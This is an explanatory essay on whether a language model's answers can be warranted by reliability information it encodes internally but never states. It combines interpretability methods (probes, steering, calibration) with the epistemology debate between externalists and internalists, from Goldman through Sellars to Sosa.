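# Whether a language model's outputs can be warranted by reliability knowledge it encodes but never states

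## What would it mean for a model to encode reliability knowledge it never states?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions in much the same fluent manner whether the answer is right or wrong. But several groups of researchers report that some of the numbers a model computes while producing an answer differ between right and wrong answers, even when the text gives no hint of the difference. *Structured but Silent* (2026), a study of such internal numbers, lists a handful of these findings. If these findings hold up, a model may encode information about how reliable its answers are without ever stating it.

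A rough human parallel is a birdwatcher who is excellent with finches but poor with warblers, and who hesitates over warblers without ever having thought that she is bad at them. Does that sensitivity make her quick identifications of finches better supported than they would otherwise be? The same question about language models concerns warrant, which is whatever makes it epistemically proper to assert, believe or rely on a claim. Warrant comes in degrees, and a warranted claim can still be false. "Reliability knowledge" here means information about how likely a source, a method or one's own answer is to be right. Part of the question is whether such information counts as knowledge when a model encodes it but never states it.

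### From a text to the next word

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the model updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, so that the vector for "it" comes to reflect what "it" refers to. The updates are additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state *h* after layer *ℓ* in a form that simplifies to:

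*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + what attention adds + what the feed-forward block adds

Attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block transforms it at each position separately. These running vectors are a model's internal states.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The capital of Australia is", it might assign 0.91 to "Canberra" and 0.05 to "Sydney" (invented figures). Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the process again. Most users see only the chosen tokens. The vector can hold thousands of numbers, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier work that found information in these vectors beyond the next-token predictions. Unstated reliability knowledge could be in that extra information or in the probabilities.

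The 0.91 is the probability of a word, not the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. If the model had been about to open with "It's Canberra", the token "Canberra" would have had a low probability at that point, though the answer would have been the same. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, nonetheless base an account of strength of belief on next-token probabilities. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no principled way to get from the probability of a word to confidence in a claim. Even if that is right, the probability may still rise and fall with the chance of a right answer, which would make it informative whether or not it counts as confidence.

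### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal states. To build one for reliability, a researcher puts a large set of questions with known answers to a model, records the internal state *h* at a chosen layer each time, and marks each answer right or wrong. A simple formula turns the state into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

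The function σ maps any number into that range. The researcher adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until *p* is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, then checks the probe on questions not used in the fitting. The model stays frozen throughout, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of the method. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015 work that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors.

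A successful probe shows that an outsider can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it. A probe may also detect something narrower than its builder hoped for. For example, one that scores well on capital cities might mostly detect how famous the country is. Millière and Buckner mention truth probes that did worse than chance on negated versions of the sentences used to train them.

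Steering tests for influence. The researcher changes an internal state in the middle of a run and watches what happens to the output. A common recipe takes the average state over each of two contrasting groups of cases, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction *v*, and adds a multiple of it:

*h*(new) = *h* + α*v*

For reliability, the two groups would be questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. Suppose that a push along *v* makes the model answer questions it otherwise declines, and a push the other way makes it decline questions it otherwise answers. The state along *v* then probably has some causal influence on answering. Barez and colleagues accept this kind of inference but warn against taking it too far. A direction that works on one set of tasks may fail on another, and a push can change several things at once, or produce the expected behaviour through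 a mechanism the model does not normally use. This last possibility is a problem for studying reliability, because the aim is to learn what the state does without a push.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses information by erasing it. Millière and Buckner describe work in which Lasri and colleagues removed the information about singular and plural from a model's states. This damaged the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, so its ordinary processing had evidently relied on that information.

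### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can come from a probe, from token probabilities or from the model's own words ("90% sure"). It can be good in two different ways.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers: of the answers that get 0.7, about 70% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

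ECE = Σ (*n*(b) / *N*) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where *n*(b) is the number of answers in bin *b*. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually report it as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

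In the invented example below, a model answers 96 of 160 questions correctly (60%). The example applies three scores to the same answers.

| Score | Confidence given | Right answers in each group | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.55 to 80 answers, 0.65 to 80 | 44 of 80, 52 of 80 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Sharp | 0.10 to 60 answers, 0.90 to 100 | 6 of 60, 90 of 100 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Inflated | 0.80 to 60 answers, 0.99 to 100 | 6 of 60, 90 of 100 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

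Flat is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for finding errors. A user who discards the lower-scoring half of its answers reduces the error rate only from 40% to 35%. With Sharp, discarding the 60 low-scoring answers reduces it to 10%, though six of those discarded are correct. Inflated ranks the answers exactly as Sharp does but gives them the wrong numbers, which a simple rescaling would fix. Rescaling wouldn't make Flat better at finding errors, because it lacks the information about individual answers.

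*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6. The scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's simulation, where discrimination was moderate (an AUROC of 0.71), cutting errors from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. A model can be calibrated just by matching its average accuracy, so discrimination is the relevant measure of whether it carries information about a particular answer rather than its answers in general.

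### Contained, used and reportable

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, separates three things that are easy to run together in talk of what a model "knows" about its own errors. A model *contains* information if an observer could in principle recover it from the model's internal states. It *uses* the information if the information actually shapes what the model does. Agolli has in mind the keeping or dropping of a conclusion under challenge, but declining to answer or looking something up would count just as well. And the information is *reportable* if it actually shapes the model's statements about itself, above all its self-assessment, the stated judgment about whether its own answer is correct or justified. (Agolli's further argument is that a system may do well to keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects.)

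Millière and Buckner say that philosophers commonly place two conditions on any internal representation. The state must carry information about something, and that information must guide later processing. These conditions correspond to containing knowledge and using it. Reportability is a further requirement, since many states could meet both conditions without ever affecting what a system outputs about itself.

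Four imagined models illustrate the differences. Each answers "Canberra" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Each also leans towards "Bujumbura" for Burundi, although Gitega replaced Bujumbura as the political capital in 2019.

Model A is merely reliable. It gets most capitals right, but nothing in its internal states distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. It answers "Bujumbura" as readily as "Canberra". Someone who has scored its answers knows that it is reliable, but the model itself doesn't encode that information. Model A is an idealisation, since a real model's token probabilities alone would probably differ somewhat between right and wrong answers.

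Model B gives the same two answers in the same way, but it contains a reliability signal, an internal state whose value varies with how likely the answer is to be right. A probe can read this value, which is high for Australia and low for Burundi. Later layers don't use the signal, so erasing it would not change any output.

In Model C, the signal also controls whether the model answers. It gives "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, but when asked for the capital of Burundi it says "I can't help with that one". If steering raises the signal, it answers "Bujumbura". Yet if a user asks how likely "Canberra" is to be right, Model C gives the same stock reply it gives to every question, that language models can make mistakes. A user who knew how Model C works could infer a good deal from the fact that it answered, but the inference would be the user's own, because the model has output no claim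 about its reliability.

Model D has everything Model C has and also puts the signal into words, answering "Canberra, almost certainly." Those words count as a report only if the signal produces them. People write "almost certainly" next to easy facts, and a model could reproduce that habit with decent calibration without drawing on its own states. *Don't Ask* (2026), a paper on numeric self-reports, cites Comsa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, which similarly requires the state to cause the report, so introspective-sounding language alone is not enough. Steering Model D's signal is one way to check. If the signal changes and "almost certainly" stays, the phrase was probably habit.

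The four models form a sequence, but real systems need not follow it. A model must contain information before it can use or report it, but it can do either without the other. It could print an honest "40% sure" beside every doubtful answer and go on answering regardless, or, like Model C, use the information without reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a case like Model C, though with a state unrelated to reliability. The experimenters planted a "pain" state that a probe could read and that changed what the models wrote, but the models' reports about themselves did not reflect it.

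Nobody could tell Models A, B and C apart using only the Australian question. More questions would show that Model C answers mainly where it is likely to be right, but so far this is only an output regularity, a pattern that correctly describes the outputs whatever produces them. A hand-written list of countries to refuse would produce the same pattern.

### The model, the claim and the user

"The output is warranted" can mean that the model is justified in believing that Canberra is the capital, if it believes anything. It can also mean that the claim, produced in this way on this occasion, has enough support for anyone to assert it. Or it can mean that the student who reads "Canberra" is entitled to rely on it.

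A user can be entitled to rely on a source that has no justification of its own. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people learn from dictionaries, and learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Nor can a model's outputs easily be treated as human testimony. A person who asserts something answers for the claim, but according to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a text-trained model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies.

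The user's entitlement to rely on an output also depends on things outside the model. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares two clinicians who use the same general-purpose model. One consults the model on its own. The other uses it through a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays conflicts between sources and requires the clinician to verify and countersign each assertion. The second clinician is plainly better placed to rely on what the model says.

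Unstated signals bear on these readings differently. Suppose Models B and C both encode the Sharp signal and are given the 160 questions in the table. Model B's users would get answers that are right 60% of the time, while Model C's users would see only the 100 high-scoring answers, 90% of which are right. The signal raises the accuracy of the answers Model C's users receive, though neither group sees it. That seems relevant to the standing of Model C's claims, but it is less clear that it helps a user who doesn't know the answers were filtered.

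Only the first reading requires models to have beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether they do. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a false belief is defective, whereas training on text alone shapes a model's states to predict text, so a false state that predicts well is not defective. They add that later training that rewards truthful answers may change this. Smolin and Wilder (2026) look to behaviour instead. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each case. For the most capable models, a single inferred number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, predicts the responses well. They leave open whether belief consists in this kind of predictability.

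Most of the question does not depend on whether models have beliefs. Experiments can show, without assuming that they do, whether an internal state varies with correctness, whether it changes what a model does, and whether it affects the model's self-assessment. If models turn out to have no beliefs, the question about the model's own justification no longer arises, but the questions about the claim and the user are unchanged.

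## Must a source know that it is reliable?

Model A, the merely reliable one of the four imagined models, gets most capitals right but encodes nothing about how often it does so. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a source like that can know anything, or whether it must also have some grasp of its own reliability. They were discussing people, animals and thermometers, and usually wrote of "justification" or "knowledge", but their dispute bears directly on warrant.

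In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, John McDowell (2018) describes externalism as the view that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a reliable way of forming beliefs, even when the believer has no idea that it is reliable. Internalists hold instead that someone who claims to know something must be able to defend her right to claim it, and so must be aware of that right.

### Process reliabilism

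Alvin Goldman gave externalism its best-known form in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). He noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which everyone regards as bad ways to form beliefs, produce many false ones, while ordinary perception, memory and sound reasoning mostly produce true ones. He concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it, a view called process reliabilism. A process here is anything that takes inputs and yields beliefs.

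Reasoning needs separate treatment, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. Goldman therefore calls a process "conditionally reliable" if it mostly yields true beliefs when it starts from true ones. The theory then has two main clauses:

- A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, such as seeing.
- A belief is also justified if it comes from a conditionally reliable process that starts from beliefs that are themselves justified.

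Neither clause mentions what the believer thinks about the process. Goldman left it open whether someone with a justified belief knows that it is justified, or could say what justifies it. A three-year-old who sees a dog can be justified in believing that there is a dog, though she has never considered whether her eyesight is reliable. Goldman did not require introspective access to the reliability of the process, but a reliabilist could. *Lecture Supplement on Alvin Goldman’s “Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge”* cites Ralph Baergen's observation that anyone who adds this requirement is both a reliabilist and an internalist.

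But Goldman did add a safeguard. Suppose a man's parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that he lost his real memories of being seven and later made up new ones. His memories are in fact fine, and he goes on trusting them. Goldman thought the man's beliefs about that year were unjustified, even though they came from a reliable memory. He therefore required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief if he had used it as well. The man fails this requirement because he could have weighed his parents' testimony, which would have changed his mind.

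Model B leans towards "Bujumbura" for Burundi while one of its internal states reads low for that answer. If Model B could consult that state but did not, this safeguard would make its answer unjustified even on Goldman's externalist theory. But only an outside probe can read the state, so it probably does not count as a process available to the model.

The theory faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Any belief comes from many types of process at once, and these can differ in reliability. When a model answers "Bujumbura", it is answering a factual question, a question about a capital, and a question about a capital that moved in 2019. The model might be right on 60% of factual questions, 95% of capitals and hardly any of the capitals that moved recently (invented figures). It is unclear which figure decides whether the answer is justified. Goldman, who raised the problem himself,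 thought that people ordinarily sort processes into broad types but admitted that he had no exact rule. A claim that Model A is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the model is reliable at.

### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour argued against externalism in "Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge" (1980), and again in a 1985 book, using a series of examples about imaginary clairvoyants. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* retells the case of Samantha, who believes that she is clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. She comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, although there is evidence that he is elsewhere. BonJour thinks it is irresponsible of her to accept this belief, and that she is therefore not justified, even if her power is reliable.

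Goldman could agree with BonJour about Samantha, since weighing the contrary evidence would have changed her mind. BonJour therefore devised a case with no contrary evidence. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true, but he has no evidence for or against it.

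BonJour argues that Norman's belief about the President is unjustified whether or not Norman believes that he is clairvoyant. If he does believe this, he has no reason to, so it cannot support his belief about the President. If he doesn't, the idea about the President has come to him from no source he knows of, and he ought to wonder why he accepts it. Norman's being right is an accident from his own point of view, though someone who knew about his power would not regard it as one.

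BonJour then supposes that Norman also believes that the Attorney General is in Chicago, on ordinary evidence that is fairly good but not enough for knowledge. Norman has to bet a very large sum, or even his life, on either this belief or his belief about the President. BonJour thinks it would plainly be more reasonable for him to bet on the Attorney General, although the belief about the President has the more reliable source. If externalism were true, Norman would know where the President is, yet it would be unreasonable for him to act on that knowledge rather than on a belief that falls short of knowledge.

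The bet is persuasive about what Norman should do, but it may not settle whether his belief has any warrant. A friend who had secretly checked fifty of Norman's hunches and found them all correct would rely on Norman's word to bet on the President's whereabouts.

Goldman replied in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) that Norman should have thought harder. He could have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed beliefs that appeared inexplicably and later proved true. He has noticed none, so he has reason to doubt the belief, and the safeguard excludes it. Goldman can therefore agree with BonJour that Norman's belief is unjustified without conceding that justification always requires awareness of reliability. But the safeguard applies only to a believer who can reason about his own record. If Norman could not, his belief would count as justified.

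Zalabardo objects more directly in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* (2006), arguing that BonJour's case against externalism relies on a highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility. This objection is important for language models because BonJour's complaint about Norman is partly that he neglects a duty to reflect critically on what he believes, and it is hard to see how Model A could neglect a duty. The rest of his complaint is that Norman's success is an accident from Norman's own point of view, and Model A may not have a point of view. Without those two ideas, the Norman case gives little reason to deny warrant to Model A's answers, though it still gives people a reason to be careful about relying on a source whose record they have not seen.

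### Sellars's two conditions

Wilfrid Sellars had already set a stricter standard in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). He considers someone who looks at a green object and says or thinks "This is green", and asks what makes this an expression of knowledge rather than a response that happens to be correct.

Sellars begins with a simple answer that he thinks is inadequate. On this answer, a remark that something is green expresses knowledge if the speaker tends to make it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. He compares this to the "thermometer view", which the philosopher H. H. Price had criticised. Such a speaker is like a thermometer that shows 20 degrees when the room is at 20 degrees. Her tendency differs from natural regularities, such as thunder following lightning, only in that she acquired it by learning a language. Sellars tries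 to repair the answer by adding two conditions.

Sellars's reliability condition is that a report must have authority. For a report that something is green, this can only mean that someone could infer from the report that a green object is present. Sellars does not think the speaker has to be following a rule in any serious sense. A report can be correct simply because it belongs to a general pattern of behaviour that a community of speakers has good reason to support.

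Sellars holds that a speaker must in some sense recognise the authority of her own report, a requirement he calls the decisive hurdle. She has to know that when she says "This is green" in standard conditions for seeing colours, something green is there. So she needs the concepts of green, of saying "This is green", and of standard conditions.

Norman and Model A both clear the first hurdle and fail at the second. Sellars bases the recognition condition on his account of what it means to attribute knowledge. On his account, calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", among the things that a person can justify. It does not describe the state empirically, as giving a person's temperature would. A speaker who had no idea why anyone should trust her colour reports could not justify them.

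Sellars adds that, to satisfy the condition, the speaker must know a general fact of the form "X is a reliable symptom of Y". Recognising one's own reliability is therefore more than a skill like knowing how to ride a bicycle. This makes it harder, though perhaps not impossible, for the recognition to be tacit.

### The regress

Traditional empiricists held that people first observe particular things and then draw general conclusions from them. Sellars makes observation depend on a general conclusion, which seems to leave nowhere to start. The objection, which he states himself, goes like this:

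1. To know by observation that something is green, a person must know that her reports of green are reliable.
2. She can learn this only from earlier cases in which she reported green and the thing was green.
3. To use the earlier cases, she must have known at the time that those things were green. By step 1, she must then have already known that her reports were reliable.

So nobody could ever make a first observation.

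Sellars rejects step 3. The person must now know from memory that the earlier things were green, but she need not have known it then. For example, a two-year-old might say "green" at the sight of grass because her parents have trained her to. Her remark is a trained response, like a thermometer's reading, and does not express knowledge. By the age of six, she has learned enough about colours, lighting and words to remember that the grass was green and that she called it green. These memories can now be her evidence that she is reliable.

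This stops the regress from running back in time, but it relies heavily on memory. People normally remember a fact because they once learned it, so if the child did not know at two that the grass was green, it is unclear what she is remembering at six. Sellars could say that she remembers the scene and can now describe it with concepts she lacked then, which seems possible for a vivid memory. But he requires that the person could now cite particular past cases, and few people remember much from the age of two. Unlike an adult, who can cite last week's cases, a child who is just becoming able to know things by observation has only early cases to cite.

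Memory raises a second problem. The child's memory that the grass was green needs its own authority, and by Sellars's standards she would presumably have to recognise that her memory is reliable. Her evidence for this would include other memories. A circle within her present knowledge has replaced the chain of earlier observations.

Sellars more or less accepts this. He says that observation reports and general knowledge support each other, but in different ways. He thinks knowledge is rational because people can question and correct any part of it, though not all of it at once. Scientists similarly use thermometers to test a theory of heat and use the theory to improve the thermometers. This still tests the theory, because the readings could have disagreed with it. The reply to the regress is therefore about as good as this account of mutual support, which someone who thinks that support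 must start somewhere will not accept.

McDowell would stop the regress earlier, at step 2. In a footnote he says it is a mistake to think that confidence in one's own reliability needs inductive grounds, meaning evidence from past cases, and then sets the matter aside. But Samantha was also confident of her powers without such grounds. If McDowell is right, something other than inductive grounds must distinguish her from an ordinary person who trusts their own eyes.

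On Sellars's reply, a language model could know nothing throughout its training and still end up with knowledge, because the earlier episodes do not have to be knowledge. But the speaker in Sellars's account can cite her past successes as evidence. A model cannot do this unless a developer or user supplies a record of its past answers and how they turned out, since training adjusts the model's weights and ordinarily leaves no such record.

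### Can someone else do the recognising?

Robert Brandom, who wrote a study guide to Sellars's essay, keeps the condition that an observer be reliable but drops the condition that she know she is. As McDowell presents Brandom's argument, people do not infer what they observe. If someone who sees that a book is red had to rely on her own reliability, she would be reasoning, "I feel inclined to say that this book is red, and I am reliable about such things, so it is red." She would then be inferring the color from a fact about herself rather than observing it.

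So a speaker can wait to appeal to her reliability until someone challenges her. Brandom goes further and says that she need not be able to appeal to it at all. It can be enough that someone else takes her to be reliable and can infer from her report that the book is red. Brandom calls this person a scorekeeper because he pictures conversation as a practice in which people keep track of what others are committed and entitled to say.

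Brandom's *Articulating Reasons* (2000) describes an archaeologist who can tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds by looking. She does not trust her eye and insists on laboratory tests before she reports anything. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks they can credit her with knowledge on the basis of the impression alone, even though she would not claim it herself.

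On this view, the friend who checked fifty of Norman's hunches could credit Norman with knowledge. Goldman would not need the friend, because he holds that a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone knows the process is reliable. Besides reliability, Brandom also requires the speaker to understand what she reports. For him, this means being able to use it as a premise and a conclusion in reasoning, so a thermometer does not qualify. If a language model does qualify, a developer who has scored its answers could be the informed attributor, though this does not yet help a user who has never seen the scores.

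McDowell objects that Brandom has overlooked Sellars's distinction between two kinds of support. Suppose a shopper says that a scarf is green and, when asked how she can tell, answers that the light is good. Her knowledge of the light is a relevant reason to trust her and supports her observation, but she did not infer the scarf's colour from it. McDowell argues that she can likewise say "I can tell a green thing when I see one" as she looks, and her knowledge that the scarf is green is still observational.

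If the shopper discovered that the lamps had a green tint, she would withdraw her claim at once. This suggests that her claim had depended on the light, although she had not been thinking about the lamps. McDowell therefore seems right that people can be aware of their reliability without turning every observation into an inference. This removes Brandom's argument for dropping the recognition condition, but it does not show that the condition is needed. For that, McDowell relies on Sellars's idea that knowledge requires being able to justify what one says, and an externalist would reject that idea.

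McDowell limits the demand. He accepts that animals without language are aware of things and even know them. A deer that runs from a wolf is responding to something that really is a reason to run, but it cannot step back and ask whether the wolf is a good enough reason. Only creatures that can do this occupy the space of reasons in the strict sense, and McDowell thinks that language makes this ability possible.

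Language models are hard to place in this division because they produce language fluently but may not be able to step back in the way he means. A model can print "But am I sure?" mid-answer whether or not what follows affects the answer.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa suggested that there are two grades of knowledge, and that each side has described one of them. In *Knowledge in Perspective* (1991), he says that a person has animal knowledge when her belief responds directly to the facts, through perception or memory for instance, with little or no reflection. She has reflective knowledge when she also understands how the belief fits into a wider picture that includes how she came to know it.

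*Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* follows Sosa in treating this as a way to accommodate both externalism and internalism. It says that small children and probably other animals can have knowledge without reflection, and that people are often tempted to include computers. It also says that David Armstrong, an early externalist, modeled knowledge on a thermometer reading. Sellars had used the same comparison to show what was missing.

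Sosa later made the two grades more exact. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), animal knowledge is "apt" belief, which means a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, as an archer's shot can hit the target because of her skill rather than a lucky gust. Reflective knowledge is then animal knowledge that one has animal knowledge. Writing *K* for animal knowledge, *K*⁺ for reflective knowledge and *p* for the claim, this gives:

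*K*⁺*p* ↔ *KKp*

The formula avoids the regress that troubled Sellars. Reflective knowledge needs a second piece of knowledge, about the first, but the second piece can be animal knowledge. So a person can gain reflective knowledge without already having any.

In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa adds the example of a huntress who has to decide which shots to take. She may hit a distant target through skill and still have been foolish to try. Her best shots succeed partly because she judged correctly that they were within her range. Model C is somewhat like her because its reliability signal determines which questions it answers, whereas Model A answers every question. The comparison holds only if a signal that controls answering amounts to a judgement about the model's chances of answering correctly, and Sosa's example doesn't settle whether it does.

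Sosa's distinction makes the dispute easier to handle, because one can ask which grade of knowledge a particular purpose requires instead of whether a model has knowledge at all. It does not end the dispute. BonJour could reply that Norman's belief is not knowledge of any grade, and that calling it "animal knowledge" assumes the point at issue.

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

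Fierro, Dhar and colleagues asked 105 people how they would define knowledge in *Defining Knowledge* (2024). About half described themselves as philosophers and 36% as computer scientists. The respondents read about an imaginary discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements based on five definitions of knowledge from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The example was about human knowledge, and the questions about language models were separate.

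Philosophers most favored a definition based on intellectual virtue, on which knowledge comes from a good way of aiming at the truth. Of the philosophers, 62% rated this definition 4 or 5, while 47% favored justified true belief and 34% opposed it. Among computer scientists, 57% favored each definition. The groups differed more over whether true belief is enough for knowledge, which 49% of the philosophers rejected and 52% of the computer scientists accepted.

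Among the philosophers, 11% said that the language models of 2024 had knowledge and 54% said that they did not. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. Both groups were more open to the idea that language models could have knowledge in principle, and 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. Only a third of the philosophers ruled it out.

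The survey's respondents were volunteers recruited largely through mailing lists, and the models have improved a great deal since then. The survey also does not settle the dispute between Goldman and Sellars. Both could agree that knowledge requires justification, because they differ over what justification requires.

One test that Fierro and colleagues propose for models is for justified true belief. They asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether platypuses are mammals. It said yes and gave a sensible step-by-step explanation when asked, which they counted as justification. But it had also said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, so it failed their stricter test for consistent belief. Sellars would require the model to be able to recognise its answer as reliable, and an explanation produced on request does not establish that it can.

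For the virtue definition, they suggest tracing an answer to the training text behind it, then using a probe to see whether the model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable text. If it does, they would say the model knows the text is reliable. But the probe would show only that the model contains this information. Their own definition requires that the model believe the claim *because* of a concern for truth, so the information would have to play some part in producing the answer.

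### What each view would demand of a language model

These philosophers all wrote about subjects that have beliefs, so to compare their demands, we have to assume, for the sake of argument, that a model has beliefs too. The table's right-hand column gives the simplest of the four imagined models that might qualify. Model D appears there with a reservation. Its reliability signal lets it say "almost certainly", but BonJour and Sellars would also want it to have a reason for trusting the signal, and McDowell would want it to be able to question its own inclination to answer.

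| View | What the model would need | Kind of demand | Simplest model that might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | A process that usually gives right answers, and no available check that would have overturned this one | Reliability only | A |
| BonJour | A reason of its own to think that its answer is likely to be right | Recognition of reliability | D, with reasons added |
| Sellars | Reliable answers, knowledge that they are reliable, and past cases to cite as evidence | Recognition of reliability | D, with a track record it can cite |
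| McDowell | Reliable answers, awareness of being reliable, and the ability to step back and question an answer | Recognition of reliability | D, if it can step back |
| Brandom | Reliable answers that it understands, and someone else who takes it to be reliable | An informed attributor | A, if it understands its answers and someone has scored them |
| Sosa, animal knowledge | Answers that are right because of its competence | Reliability only | A |
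| Sosa, reflective knowledge | A competent assessment of its own competence as well | At least a reliability signal that it uses | C, if its signal counts as an assessment |

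## Can unstated reliability knowledge justify an output?

A reliability signal that a model never states could affect the warrant of its answers in three ways. It could make the process that produces them more reliable. It could act as a guard, so that the model would have withheld a given answer had the signal been absent. Or it could be a ground, the model's own reason for its answer, which Sellars's recognition condition would require. One signal might play all three roles, but a researcher would need different evidence for each.

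### A more reliable process

In a hypothetical example, a model would get 700 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, and an internal signal is present for 650 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 650 | 50 | 93% |
| Signal absent | 50 | 250 | 17% |
| All questions | 700 | 300 | 70% |

If the model answers only when the signal is present, it gives 700 answers, of which 650 (about 93%) are right. It avoids 250 errors but loses 50 correct answers. On Goldman's theory, these 700 answers are better justified than before because a more reliable process produces them, even if the model never mentions the signal.

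But the figure of 93% raises the generality problem again. The model's answer "Canberra", given with the signal present, can be described as an answer (70% reliable), as a signalled answer (93%), or more narrowly still. Suppose that 80 of the 700 signalled answers are about capitals that have moved, and only half of those are right. They account for 40 of the 50 errors, so 98% of the other 620 answers are right. If we kept narrowing the description until it covered only this question on this occasion, the reliability would be either 100% or zero, and every true answer would count as perfectly justified.

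One sensible restriction is to count only what helped produce the output. If the signal controls whether the model answers, it is part of the process, and 93% is a better measure of that process's reliability than 70%. Model B contains the same signal but answers everything. An observer could sort Model B's answers by the signal and find that 93% of those with it are right, but the model would have given the same answers without the signal, so the signal adds nothing to their warrant.

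The sorting might still reveal a difference in how the model produces its answers. Perhaps Model B recalls some capitals from many mentions in its training text and guesses others by naming the largest city, and the signal accompanies recall. Recall is then more reliable than guessing, so recalled answers have more warrant, but they would have just as much without the signal.

The restriction does not help with the moved capitals. If the model handles them the same way as the others, they belong to the same process, and the 93% figure applies to them too. Yet a user who knew that half of the answers about moved capitals were wrong should not rely on that figure for them. So the correct figure for judging the model's process may not be the one to use when deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

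### A guard on each answer

When Model C outputs "Canberra", its signal does not change the answer, but without that signal the model would have declined to answer. Similarly, a factory inspector does not change a sound brake by passing it, but drivers have more reason to trust the brake if she would have rejected a bad one.

A model can be reliable without being guarded against error. Suppose a second model has no signal, answers all 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. It is more reliable than the guarded model, at 95% against 93%, but nothing in it would have stopped any of its 50 errors. The guarded model stops 250 of its 300 errors, or 83%. This difference matters when the questions get harder. On a new set where each model would get only half the answers right if it answered every question, the unguarded model's accuracy falls to 50%. About 85% of the guarded model's answers would be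 right if the signal still picked out right and wrong answers at the same rates. That is a big assumption, since a signal that works on one kind of question may not work on another.

Model C would have declined to answer if the signal had been absent, but that does not mean it would have declined if its answer had been wrong. Suppose the signal mostly reflects how famous a country is. If the model had learned that Australia's capital was Sydney, the signal would have been just as strong, and the model would have answered "Sydney". Such a signal guards against mistakes about obscure countries but not against this one. To test whether the signal guards against mistakes like "Sydney", a researcher could compare right and wrong answers about equally famous countries and see whether the signal still differs.

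A real guard would satisfy Goldman's safeguard, because the model has run an available check that did not overturn the answer. It would not satisfy BonJour. Suppose that Norman, who doesn't know he is clairvoyant, also has a filter in his brain that suppresses bad hunches before he notices them. The hunches he notices would be very reliable, but he would still have no idea why he should trust them.

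Agolli describes a guard of this kind, in which an internal signal determines which conclusions an agent keeps when they are challenged. Agolli allows that this could be a competence whose output the agent does not possess as evidence. For BonJour and Sellars, justification depends on whether the agent possesses it as evidence.

### States that are cut off from reasoning

The main objection to treating an unstated signal as a ground is that the signal may be too isolated from everything else the subject does. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called psychological states "subdoxastic" if they help cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, the experimenter Julesz showed each of a person's eyes a pattern of random dots. The patterns were identical except that Julesz had shifted a section of one of them sideways. People saw that section in front of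 the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have measured the mismatch, but they could not say why some dots looked nearer.

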